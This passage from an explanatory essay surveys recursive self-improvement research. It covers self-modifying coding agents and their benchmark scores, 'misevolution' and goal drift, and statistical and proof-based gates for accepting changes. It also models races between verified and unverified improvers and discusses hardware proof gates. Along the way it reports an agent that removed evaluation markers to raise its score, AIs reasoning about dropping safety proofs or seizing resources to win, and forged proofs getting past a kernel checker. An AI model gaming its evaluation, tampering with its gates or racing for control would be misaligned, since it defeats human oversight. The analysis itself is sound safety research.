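Liu and colleagues then tried the Polyglot scaffolds on harder repository tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The original scaffold solved 16.7 per cent of them, the new machine's solved 26.7 per cent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's solved only 13.3 per cent. So changes that improve an agent on one benchmark can make it worse at related work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs and that public benchmark tasks may have been in the models' training data.

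These scores also depend heavily on the language model, which stays fixed. Liu and colleagues' starting agent, running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 68.3 per cent of the 60 tasks before it had changed anything. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved fewer of the same tasks after a full run with 2025 models. The starting scaffolds may differ, but the newer language model seems to have contributed more than a full run of self-improvement.

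Other systems have loosened some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as also able to edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools for itself while it works on a problem. AIDE², described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, a sensible precaution after the episode with the markers. All these systems are hard to rank because their published scores come from different models and sets of tasks.

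### What can get worse while the score improves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects in agents that learn from experience. They found these effects, which they call misevolution, even in agents built on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security flaws when they wrote and reused tools.

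This can happen without any change to the model's weights. For example, a customer service agent might remember that its most popular past answers were refunds, and start offering refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. Its score would go up, but its goal would drift as the small changes added up, even though no single memory would look like a change of goal.

Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a tension between utility and learning. A change that helps an agent fit its present data better may also make it so flexible that it can no longer learn much about new cases from those data.

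A standard result in learning theory shows why. Suppose an agent picks one rule out of H possible rules after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the chosen rule's error rate on those examples and its true error rate is at most

√[(ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n].

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent chooses among 2¹⁰ rules. If it has rewritten itself so that it can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, the limit rises to 59 points, and even an error rate of zero on the examples would guarantee very little. These limits are for the worst case, and large neural networks often predict well despite being extremely flexible.

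The agent in this model accepts a change only if it can prove that the change raises its immediate utility, so systems that require proof can have this problem too. Schmidhuber's target theorem is stricter because it covers the rest of the machine's life, including what the machine would fail to learn. The model is therefore stronger evidence against relying on proofs of short-term gain than against the Gödel machine itself.

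*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to human oversight. People correct an AI system with a limited number of examples and rely on it to generalise from them. A system that has become flexible enough to fit every correction separately can learn each one and behave no better elsewhere. The paper argues that the guarantees survive only if the range of models the system can turn itself into stays bounded. A rival could ignore such a restriction on self-improvement.

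### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

A self-improver can also accept a change only when tests provide strong statistical evidence for it, which is a weaker standard than proof but a stricter one than a simple comparison of scores. But a self-improver tries many changes, so even a strict test is likely to let some useless ones through eventually. If the test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting any given useless change, the chance that it accepts at least one out of 40 is 87 per cent.

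The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues starts with a total error budget and divides it among all the attempts the system will ever make. If the budget is δ, attempt number k can receive

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With an error budget of 5 per cent, the first attempt may use 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. The shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many attempts follow. The chance of making at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each error, so the system has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. This holds only if the tests are fair samples of what the system is supposed to be good at.

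The gate can collect the evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each task that the new version will do better than the old one. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The gate accepts the change when the stake reaches 1/α_k. It can check the stake at any time, so it can stop early if a change is clearly good.

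Later attempts need more evidence because their share of the budget is smaller. For a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues give a number that is enough to detect a real improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β)]².

The table applies this to a total budget of 5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of detection. Both versions have to attempt every task.

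| Attempt | Permitted error | Tasks to detect a 10-point gain | Tasks to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2,400 | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 3,700 | 92,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 126,000 |

These numbers aren't minimums, because better tests need fewer tasks. The size of the gain affects the number of tasks more than the number of attempts does. Testing the hundredth attempt takes roughly twice as many tasks as testing the first, but confirming a gain one fifth as large takes 25 times as many. A system that has already found the big improvements will spend most of its effort confirming small ones.

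Whether this is practical depends on how much time and money a test takes. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tried two rounds of changes to its learning rate. In the first round, the new version was 11.9 points more accurate on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images, and the gate accepted it. The second round's candidate scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no advantage on the separate images, so the gate rejected it. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while training took around four hours. Coding agents are more expensive to test. Zhang and colleagues paid about $350 to test one on 60 SWE-bench tasks. At that price, having two agents each attempt 2,400 tasks would cost about $28,000, more than they spent on their entire run.

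### How much speed a careful gate loses

Wu and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small numerical problem, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that made eight comparisons per proposal accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs. The statistical gate never did, and it ended up solving 77.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 75.8 per cent for the eight-comparison gate. But it used nearly nine times as many comparisons. When they made the problem stricter, neither gate made an error and both ended with the same score, so the extra comparisons gave no benefit.

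In other simulations, the system improved somewhat less with the error budget. A gate that allowed a 5 per cent error at every attempt accepted 5.36 good changes per run. The budgeted gate accepted 5.03 and needed about 20 per cent more evidence. Most of the errors it prevented were changes that would not have affected the score. Wu and colleagues also prove that, if each attempt can provide only limited evidence, a system with a fixed lifetime error budget will eventually stop accepting changes. It can avoid this by running larger tests over time.

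Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a looser rule. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than preventing every error. Each accepted change lets the gate take more risk on the next proposal. If the remaining error budget is 5 per cent and the gate allocates a tenth of it to a proposal, it may use an error level of 0.5 per cent with no changes accepted so far, or 2.5 per cent with four accepted. A language model suggests beforehand how much of the budget to allocate to each proposal.

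Gao and colleagues tested the gate on agents that answer questions and write programs. With a greedy gate, which accepted any version with a higher score, 45.6 per cent of the accepted changes did not actually improve the agent. TRUST reduced that share to 2.8 per cent, and its agents also improved the most, by an average of 24.8 points.

This result goes against the assumption that the less careful system improves faster. If nearly half the changes a system accepts are mistakes, a better test for accepting changes can help the system more than the extra testing slows it down. The advantage disappears when harmful proposals are rare or tests are very resource-intensive. Limiting the share of bad changes also offers little protection if a single one could destroy the system or its goal.

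These gates, like the proof checker in Li and colleagues' Lean agent, must be kept where the system can't tamper with them. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the budget record in a protected layer, and any change to that layer needs a separate justification.

### From better scaffolds to better models

AI laboratories use AI systems in the research that produces new models, which is the part of self-improvement that the Darwin Gödel Machine left out. The loop is much slower because it includes training runs and people's decisions. It also has an arithmetical limit that is easy to overlook. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it k times faster, while the rest goes on one step at a time as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

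1 / (1 − a + a/k).

If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research would be only 1.33 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to halve the total time. AI could therefore lead a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly, particularly if experiments have to wait for chips.

### Accidental self-improvement

These systems improved themselves because their designers built the loop, chose the score and told the agents to look for improvements. The agent that removed the markers succeeded in a way nobody wanted, but it was already trying to change its own code because that was its assigned task.

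Misevolution comes somewhat closer to accidental self-improvement, since nobody intended the loss of safety, but the designers did intend the agents to learn. A clear case would be an agent with an ordinary task that altered its own code or memory unasked, became more capable as a result, and kept the change for later tasks. Live-SWE-Agent isn't an example of this, but it suggests that the step from doing a task to improving one's tools for it can be small, which makes accidental self-improvement plausible.

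### The race nobody has run

No experiment appears to have made a verified improver compete with an unverified one. Gao and colleagues come closest by comparing a careful gate with a greedy one in the same loop, but both gates rely on tests, and the agents don't compete for anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine's controls likewise compare one unverified improver with another.

Two copies of an agent could compete in a small race using ordinary software. Both would start with the same budget and try to speed up a library of routines. One would keep only changes it had proved correct, while the other would keep any change that passed its tests. Each could earn computing time according to how well its routines worked on new inputs. The race would measure how much of a disadvantage the proof requirement is where proofs are easiest to find, but it would not show what happens when the improvements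 are new neural networks.

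## When a faster, unverified improver overtakes

Suppose a verified improver starts with ten times the resources of an unverified one but grows more slowly because it has to find proofs. How long its lead lasts depends on how much the search for proofs slows its growth and how often the unverified improver ruins itself. A small model with assumed numbers can illustrate how these two factors compare.

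### How long a tenfold lead lasts

Let the unverified improver's resources grow at a rate g. The verified improver gives up a fraction t of that growth, so its resources grow at (1 − t)g. Each month the unverified improver also runs a risk h of making a change that destroys it. After T months, the expected ratio of unverified to verified resources has changed by a factor of

exp((tg − h)T).

If the unverified improver's resources double every four months, g is about 0.173 a month. With t at 20 per cent, tg is about 0.035, so the unverified improver gains roughly 3.5 per cent a month on its rival. It needs to gain a factor of ten, which takes about 66 months if it never ruins itself. If h is 1 per cent a month, the expected ratio reaches one after about 93 months. If h is above about 3.5 per cent, the expected ratio falls and never reaches one.

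The result depends heavily on t:

| Growth given up for proofs | Overtaking time, no failures | Overtaking time, 1% risk a month | Highest risk at which the expected ratio still rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 443 months | Never | 0.5% a month |
| 20% | 66 months | 93 months | 3.5% a month |
| 50% | 27 months | 30 months | 8.7% a month |
| 95% | 14 months | 15 months | 16% a month |

A system that spends a day on a proof after each month of training loses about 3 per cent of its growth. One that spends 20 hours proving the code from each hour of programming loses about 95 per cent, and its tenfold lead over an unverified rival then lasts little more than a year.

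These times apply only if growth can continue. With no failures, the unverified improver must multiply its resources by L^(1/t) to make up a lead of L, however short its doubling time. For a tenfold lead, that factor is 100,000 if t is 20 per cent. If t is 3 per cent, it is about 10³³, far more than the Earth could supply. If chips or electricity run out before the unverified improver catches up, the verified improver is still ahead when growth stops.

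The limit on failures can also be stated per doubling of resources, so that it doesn't depend on the doubling time. With t at 20 per cent, the expected ratio rises as long as the unverified improver has less than about a 13 per cent chance of ruining itself each time its resources double. If each doubling takes 100 self-modifications, the risk of ruin from each one can be up to about 0.14 per cent.

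Only changes that stop a system from competing count towards h, so goal drift usually doesn't.

### Why many rivals matter

The 93-month figure is an average over two different outcomes. A lineage, meaning a system and its successors, either overtakes after 66 months or ruins itself before then. If the risk of ruin is 1 per cent a month, a lineage's probability of surviving that long is about 0.51. A verified improver with one such rival therefore has a nearly even chance of never being overtaken.

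A verified improver with ten independent rivals, each starting with a tenth of its resources, would stay ahead only if all ten failed. The probability that at least one survives for 66 months is above 0.999.

The limit on h is also weaker when there are many rivals. When h is 5 per cent a month, the expected ratio falls, and a single lineage has a 3.6 per cent chance of lasting 66 months. But among 100 such lineages, the probability that at least one lasts that long is about 97 per cent. The average over lineages is a poor guide because the threat to the verified improver comes from the lineage that lasts longest.

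Together, these rivals begin with more resources than a single rival would have. If they split one tenth of the verified improver's resources, each starts with a hundredth of that improver's resources and needs about 133 months to overtake it. The probability that at least one survives that long is still about 95 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that the unverified improvers fail independently. They might all run the same open model, use the same tests or copy each other's successful changes, and a flaw in any of these could ruin them together. If every failure hit all ten at once, ten would be no more likely than one to overtake the system that requires proofs. Real rivals would probably share some failures but not all.

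### When growth accelerates

A self-improver may grow faster as it gets better at improving itself. One way to represent this is to let its resources, x, grow at a rate of

a x^(1+e).

If e is zero, every doubling takes the same time. If e is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and if e is 0.1, each takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. For any e above zero, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so x would reach infinity by a certain date.

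Nothing physical becomes infinite, but the date provides a way to compare two systems. A system that starts with x reaches it after 1/(e a x^e). A verified improver that grows at (1 − t) times the normal speed takes 1/(1 − t) times as long from the same start. It gets there first, and never loses its lead on the way, if it begins with more than

(1 − t)^(−1/e)

times its rival's resources.

For example, take e = 1 and a t of 20 per cent, and suppose that the unverified improver would reach infinity in 12 months. A verified improver with twice the resources would take 7.5 months, so it stays ahead. With a lead of only 1.2, it would take 12.5 months, and its rival would overtake it. The table gives the lead it needs in other cases:

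| Growth given up for proofs | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 10¹³ |

Under steady growth with a t of 20 per cent, a tenfold lead delays the unverified improver's overtaking by only 66 months. Under accelerating growth, the same lead keeps the verified improver ahead permanently if e is at least about 0.1. The leader speeds up sooner because it is bigger, which can more than make up for the time it spends on proofs. If growth hits a physical ceiling, an even smaller lead may be enough, because the rival has less time to catch up.

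It is unclear how reassuring this is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this sort of growth is hard to achieve, so e may be above zero only for a while, if at all. Acceleration also helps whichever system is ahead, and the tenfold lead was an assumption. If proofs also delay a verified improver's start, the unverified one could well be ahead, and acceleration would then make its lead permanent.

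### Fast takeoff and many competitors

These calculations bear on a comment that loup-vaillant made on XiXiDu's interview. Loup-vaillant saw a contradiction between Schmidhuber's belief in very fast self-improvement and his expectation that many AIs would compete. Loup-vaillant thought the first AI would hardly be rational to hold back from taking over the world unless its utility function specifically required it to.

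Fast growth turns a short delay into an enormous lead. If resources double every four months, a rival that starts a year late is behind by a factor of eight. If they double every hour, starting a day late puts it behind by a factor of about 17 million. Rivals rarely start together, but if two did and grew at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same however fast they grew.

A faster-growing rival has hardly any chance of making up for this. With t at 20 per cent, it would have to multiply its resources by about 10³⁶. If it started with a gram of chips, it would need chips weighing as much as several hundred suns. So loup-vaillant's objection is largely right if the resources that AIs compete for grow as quickly as their intelligence.

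In Schmidhuber's scenario, somebody posts a recipe, so thousands of users might start within hours of each other. But whoever wrote the recipe could have started earlier, and some users would have far more computing power than others. David Krueger mentions these existing differences in power in his reply. He adds that an AGI without physical means might run into many practical problems, and that the outcome depends on what robots and networks exist at the time.

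Krueger's point suggests a way to reconcile Schmidhuber's claims. An AI might improve its software in a day but still need years to acquire factories and power stations. Several others could become just as intelligent before any of them controlled much of the world. A fast takeoff in intelligence could therefore still leave a long contest for resources, unless a few days of extra thinking were enough to seize the resources that already exist.

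### The error threshold

Biologists have studied the limit on careless copying since 1971, when the chemist Manfred Eigen modelled molecules that replicate with errors. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains this limit with two types. The first leaves more offspring, but some of them are mutants of the second type. The second leaves fewer offspring, and its own mutants die. Each type's success depends on its replacement rate, the number of offspring multiplied by the fraction without mutations.

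Suppose the first type leaves three offspring and the second leaves two, a tenth of which die. The second type's replacement rate is then 1.8. If a fifth of the first type's offspring are mutants, its rate is 2.4 and it persists. If half are mutants, its rate is 1.5 and it eventually disappears. The error threshold is 40 per cent mutants, where the two rates are equal.

Bull and colleagues call what happens beyond the threshold an error catastrophe. It differs from extinction, which happens only when no type can replace itself. At a rate of 1.5, the first type would grow if it were alone, but a type that copies itself more faithfully displaces it. The limit of 3.5 per cent a month in the growth model is a threshold of the same kind. An unverified improver that exceeds it may still grow, but it loses share of the resources to a verified rival.

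Eigen was interested in long molecules, for which the threshold becomes stricter. *Quasispecies in population of compositional assemblies* describes it as a relation between how much information a replicating system can store and its error rate per digit. If each of L digits has a small chance u of a harmful error, the fraction of error-free copies is about exp(−uL). A type that reproduces σ times as fast as its competitors can therefore persist only if

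L < ln σ / u.

With t at 20 per cent, the unverified improver gains a factor of 1.15 on its rival each time its resources double, and ln 1.15 is about 0.14. If its redesigns over that period introduce a fatal error into one line of code in 100,000, it can depend on at most about 14,000 lines (0.14 × 100,000). To depend on ten times as many, it has to make a tenth as many errors per line. An unverified improver therefore has to make fewer errors per line as it becomes more complex, and the extra testing may reduce its speed advantage.

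Two features of software make the limit looser than this suggests. A computer can copy a file exactly, so errors come from redesigns, not copying. A system can also test a new version and restore the old one. This corresponds to back mutation in Bull and colleagues' model, where mutants of the second type turn back into the first. They find that even a little back mutation mathematically removes the strict threshold, but it takes a lot to make a practical difference. An archive of earlier versions can provide that much, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did.

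Staying below the threshold doesn't protect a goal that has no effect on how fast a system gathers resources. If 1 per cent of systems drift each month and drifted goals never change back, only about half the population still has the original goal after 66 months. An unverified lineage can therefore be careful enough to overtake a verified one and still lose its original goal.

### When the agents choose how much risk to take

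A verified improver that saw a rival gaining on it could stop requiring proofs. Oesterheld expects this temptation to be greater for AIs than for human factions. Most people's values are similar compared with the goals a random AI might have, so a country may prefer its enemy's victory to a takeover by an uncontrolled AI. But an AI with human values that faces an AI with strange values has less to lose from a risky change to itself. Oesterheld also sees reason for hope, since AIs may be better at communicating and negotiating compromises.

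A small decision problem makes it possible to check the claim. Suppose that an AI's rival has already stopped using proofs. The AI will win with a probability of 0.2 if it continues to require proof and 0.5 if it doesn't. It values its own victory at 1 if its goals survive and at 0 if they drift, and it values its rival's victory at r. If k is the probability that its goals survive without proofs, its options are worth

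- with proof: 0.2 + 0.8r
- without proof: 0.5k + 0.5r.

The AI does better by dropping the proof requirement if k is above 0.4 + 0.6r. If the rival's goals are so strange that its victory is worth nothing, the AI should drop the requirement when its own goals have more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving. If the rival's victory is worth 0.5, that chance must be above 70 per cent. Oesterheld's claim holds in this example, and the effect is large.

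It depends, however, on what a drifted successor is worth. Call this d. The AI should then drop proof if k is above

0.4 + 0.6(r − d)/(1 − d).

If the AI values its rival's victory and a drifted successor equally, it should gamble only if its goals have more than a 40 per cent chance of surviving, whether it considers both outcomes worthless or fairly good. This threshold depends on how much worse the rival is than the drifted successor. Goals that drift gradually may keep much of their original content. If a drifted successor is worth 0.3 and the rival's victory is worth nothing, the AI should gamble even if its exact goals have only a 15 per cent chance of surviving. So Oesterheld may have understated the danger for AIs that expect their goals to drift only a little.

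The AI also has less reason to gamble if proofs hardly reduce its chance of winning. If that chance were 45 per cent with proofs and 50 per cent without, the AI would need at least a 90 per cent chance of keeping its goals to justify skipping proofs, even against a rival whose victory was worth nothing to it.

Its rival may be making the same decision. Suppose that both AIs start out requiring proof and have equal chances, and that if only one stops, it wins with a probability of 0.8. Each values the other's victory and its own drifted successors at 0. The table shows what each can expect:

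| Chance that goals survive without proof | Both require proof | Only one drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 each | 0.56 for the one that drops it, 0.2 for the other | 0.35 each |
| 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.4 for the one that drops it, 0.2 for the other | 0.25 each |

In the first row, each AI does better by dropping the proof requirement whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.35 instead of 0.5. In the second row, an AI should keep requiring proof if it expects its rival to do so, and drop the requirement otherwise. An AI that wrongly suspects its rival of dropping the requirement could therefore start a race, which a credible agreement between them could prevent.

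Oesterheld says that such races can lead to unintended outcomes "with near certainty". A single gamble in this example doesn't make an unintended outcome nearly certain, since the winner's goals survive 50 or 70 per cent of the time, but repeated gambles could. If a system's goals have a 70 per cent chance of surviving each of ten rounds, they have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

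Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could make this decision too, since it may delete its proof searcher once it has proved that doing so is useful. Suppose its axioms give it the same chances of winning, put the chance of keeping its goals at 0.6 or more, and assign no value to the rival's victory. Dropping proof is then worth at least 0.3 and keeping it is worth 0.2, so the machine can prove the target theorem as long as no later rewrite would do better. It would then drop proof despite a known risk of up to 40 per cent of losing its goals.

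The machine would need to know only that its goals had a greater than 0.4 chance of surviving, not the exact chance. But a false axiom about its rival could lead the machine to gamble when it was in fact safely ahead.

### A race in which each team chooses its safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of human developers, but the reasoning also applies to AIs that build their own successors. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

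A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − E, where E is the enmity between them. In the decision problem above, E is either 1, which makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster, or 0.5, which makes it worth 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. When every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. Call the lead Δ. To win, the second team would have to make its own safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − E). The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as the leader's safety is at most

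Δ/E.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5. It can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
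|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column, which is consistent with Oesterheld's claim. His "near certainty" occurs as μ approaches zero, where skill hardly matters and a team can win only by taking risks, so the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. When μ is large, teams gain little by cutting safety, and the risk falls.

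In the model, risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This complicates Oesterheld's hope that AIs will be better at communicating. AIs that can inspect each other's code may find it easier to reach a compromise, but if they fail, they will know exactly how close the race is. However, at an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

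Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or fully public. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race in which the winner gets everything. In their model, taking a risk raises a team's score once, by a fixed amount, and doesn't make the score grow faster. The model therefore describes the last stage of a race better than the years of compounding growth before it.

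### A race in which successful strategies spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes less foresight. In its model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever has done better. A safe developer takes W rounds to finish a race. An unsafe one moves s times as fast and avoids a small safety cost in each round, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has gained. The pair shares a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

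Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then copy what the other developer did in the previous round. Unsafe developers may be caught, in which case they gain nothing that round.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the benefits of each round. Measure payoffs as a share of the prize per round. Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. Safety is therefore better for everyone if

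p > 1 − 1/s.

But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer gets nothing and the unsafe one gets (1 − p)s. To find which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues compare each strategy's total against both kinds of opponent. Safety comes out ahead if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for everyone once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but it spreads only once the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between these values, developers imitate each other and all end up worse off. If a verified improver gives up 20 per cent of its growth, an unsafe rival is in effect 1.25 times as fast, and the range is 20 to 73 per cent.

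Below the range, unsafe development spreads and is also better for the developers on average, because the speed is worth the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only within the range and could do harm below it. They report that the results stay the same if setbacks also hurt the other developers in a short race. But this counts only the developers' payoffs, and people outside the race might still object to a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

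More developers make the problem worse because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. Unsafe development then spreads against everyone's interests under a wider range of conditions, and there are no longer any conditions under which safety spreads by itself.

When the race is so long that the final prize hardly matters, safe developers and those who copy their opponents usually take over. An unsafe developer risks losing the steady benefits it has built up, and it loses more if it is caught. In some of these cases, Han and colleagues find that developers would be better off taking more risks. In the growth model, by contrast, more time helps the unverified improver because its advantage compounds. In Han and colleagues' model, a faster developer gets a larger share of a fixed benefit in each round but doesn't become any faster in the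 next one.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the possibility that unsafe behaviour lengthens the race, for instance by damaging people's trust in AI. For a verified improver, a more important assumption is that a safe developer gets none of the prize even if its unsafe rival has a setback. Suppose instead that whichever developer avoids a setback gets the whole prize, and that setbacks are independent. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safety then spreads once the risk of a setback exceeds about 59 per cent, instead of 78 per cent. Safety becomes better for everyone only at about 58 per cent, because two unsafe developers now lose the prize only if both have a setback. Unsafe development therefore spreads against the group's interest only when the risk is between about 58 and 59 per cent.

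A verified improver might well take over a failed rival's assets, such as its chips and customers. This can happen only if the rival fails before it has taken the verified improver's own resources, and if the failure does not destroy everything else as well.

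## What could keep a verified improver from being displaced

A verified improver can't count on its rivals ruining themselves before they overtake it. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts proposals for dealing with dangerous AI into societal measures, external constraints on AI systems, and choices about their internal design. Some proposals of each kind would also affect a race between self-improvers. People could keep self-improvement methods secret or deny resources to systems that offer no proof. The AIs could agree to stop racing, or the verified improver could settle for less than a proof.

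### Withholding the recipe

Schmidhuber's argument starts with somebody posting a recipe for self-improvement. In the comments on XiXiDu's interview, the reader jimrandomh agreed with the argument but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't also concluded that whoever finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. Jimrandomh suspected that academics find refusing to publish unthinkable.

Secrets of this kind can leak. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, recall that after Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the model's weights leaked within a week and were soon on file-sharing networks. A recipe could leak even more easily, since it may be short enough to explain in a conversation.

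Other groups might also find the recipe themselves. Another commenter on the interview, Daniel_Burfoot, noted that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis first published work on their theory of learning in 1968, but the support vector machine, which builds on that theory, arrived only in the 1990s. He concluded that the ideas behind the next big advances are probably already public. This suggests that rivals will have most of the ideas they need but could take decades to combine them.

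The delay depends heavily on how many groups are looking for the recipe. If one group has a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, the chance that the group still hasn't found it after three years is 73 per cent. With ten such groups working independently, the chance that none has found it by then falls to about 4 per cent.

Secrecy could also slow down verified improvers more than unverified ones. If a practical Gödel machine were kept secret, anybody could still build an unverified improver, because published papers already describe systems that rely on tests, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in considerable detail. Secrecy helps a verified improver mainly if its own developers hold the secret and use the time to build a lead.

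### Making proof a condition of access

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that people with bad intentions will be able to get powerful AI, and they propose to control what the AI can do by changing the hardware it needs. They start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will meet a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

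Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that can't run anything else. They also want "provable contracts", which are conditions that secure hardware would check before letting a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser act. Other contracts would set rules for how people may change these, such as a voting procedure. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design program, its chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

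The gates wouldn't need to be as intelligent as the systems they control, because a gate that only checks proofs leaves the harder task of finding them to the system seeking approval. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes up 300 lines of Python. Such a gate would avoid the regress in Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor.

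In a race, gates matter because they slow the growth of systems without proofs. Suppose proofs reduce a verified improver's growth by a share t, and the gates reduce an unverified one's growth by a share b. The verified improver keeps its lead if b is greater than t. If t is 20 per cent, the gates have to block just over 20 per cent of the rival's growth. If t is 95 per cent, they have to block more than 95 per cent, so hardly anything useful can remain outside them.

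Gates protect a verified improver from competition only if unverified improvers can't pass them, which depends on where the gates are. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach to an action a short certificate that the action satisfies an agreed rule. The proposal places no other restrictions on the agent's design, so an unverified improver could change itself by trial and error and still supply a valid certificate for each action. Such a gate might protect people from the harms that the rule covers, but unverified improvers could still compete with verified ones.

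A proof check built into the chips is stricter, because every new version of a self-improver is a program that has to pass it. But the proof would only have to show that the version meets a public safety specification, not that it serves the system's own utility function. A system could still drift from its original goal as long as each version met the specification.

### A working gate and its bugs

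Proof gates already exist on a small scale. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, lets users load small extension programs, and a component called the verifier rejects any that it can't show to be safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The second record may use only the space left by the first, so the program never writes past the end. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting point and length separately, each as a value between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end as far as byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

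Two recent projects let users supply a proof when the verifier's own analysis fails. For this program, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes, and shows that the starting point and the length always add up to 800. In these projects, the kernel could use such proofs to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

Cai and colleagues then found 13 bugs in the part of the kernel that checks these proofs. For some steps, the checker read the premises and accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get an unsafe program accepted. Tegmark and Omohundro emphasise that a superintelligent system can't prove something false, but if it found a bug like this, it could get an invalid proof accepted.

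Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker, Keel, and proved that it accepts a proof only if the condition being proved really holds. Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as the old checker. The kernel's safety still depends on parts that their proof doesn't cover, including the verifier that determines what needs proving and the compiler that translates Keel into machine code. So people can build a reliable way to check small programs, but even an expert team's first version may contain serious mistakes.

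### What a gate can't decide

Even a checker without bugs will keep out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must keep out every program that would perform a forbidden action. Running an unsafe program for long enough will show that it is unsafe, but no finite evidence is enough to certify every safe one. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

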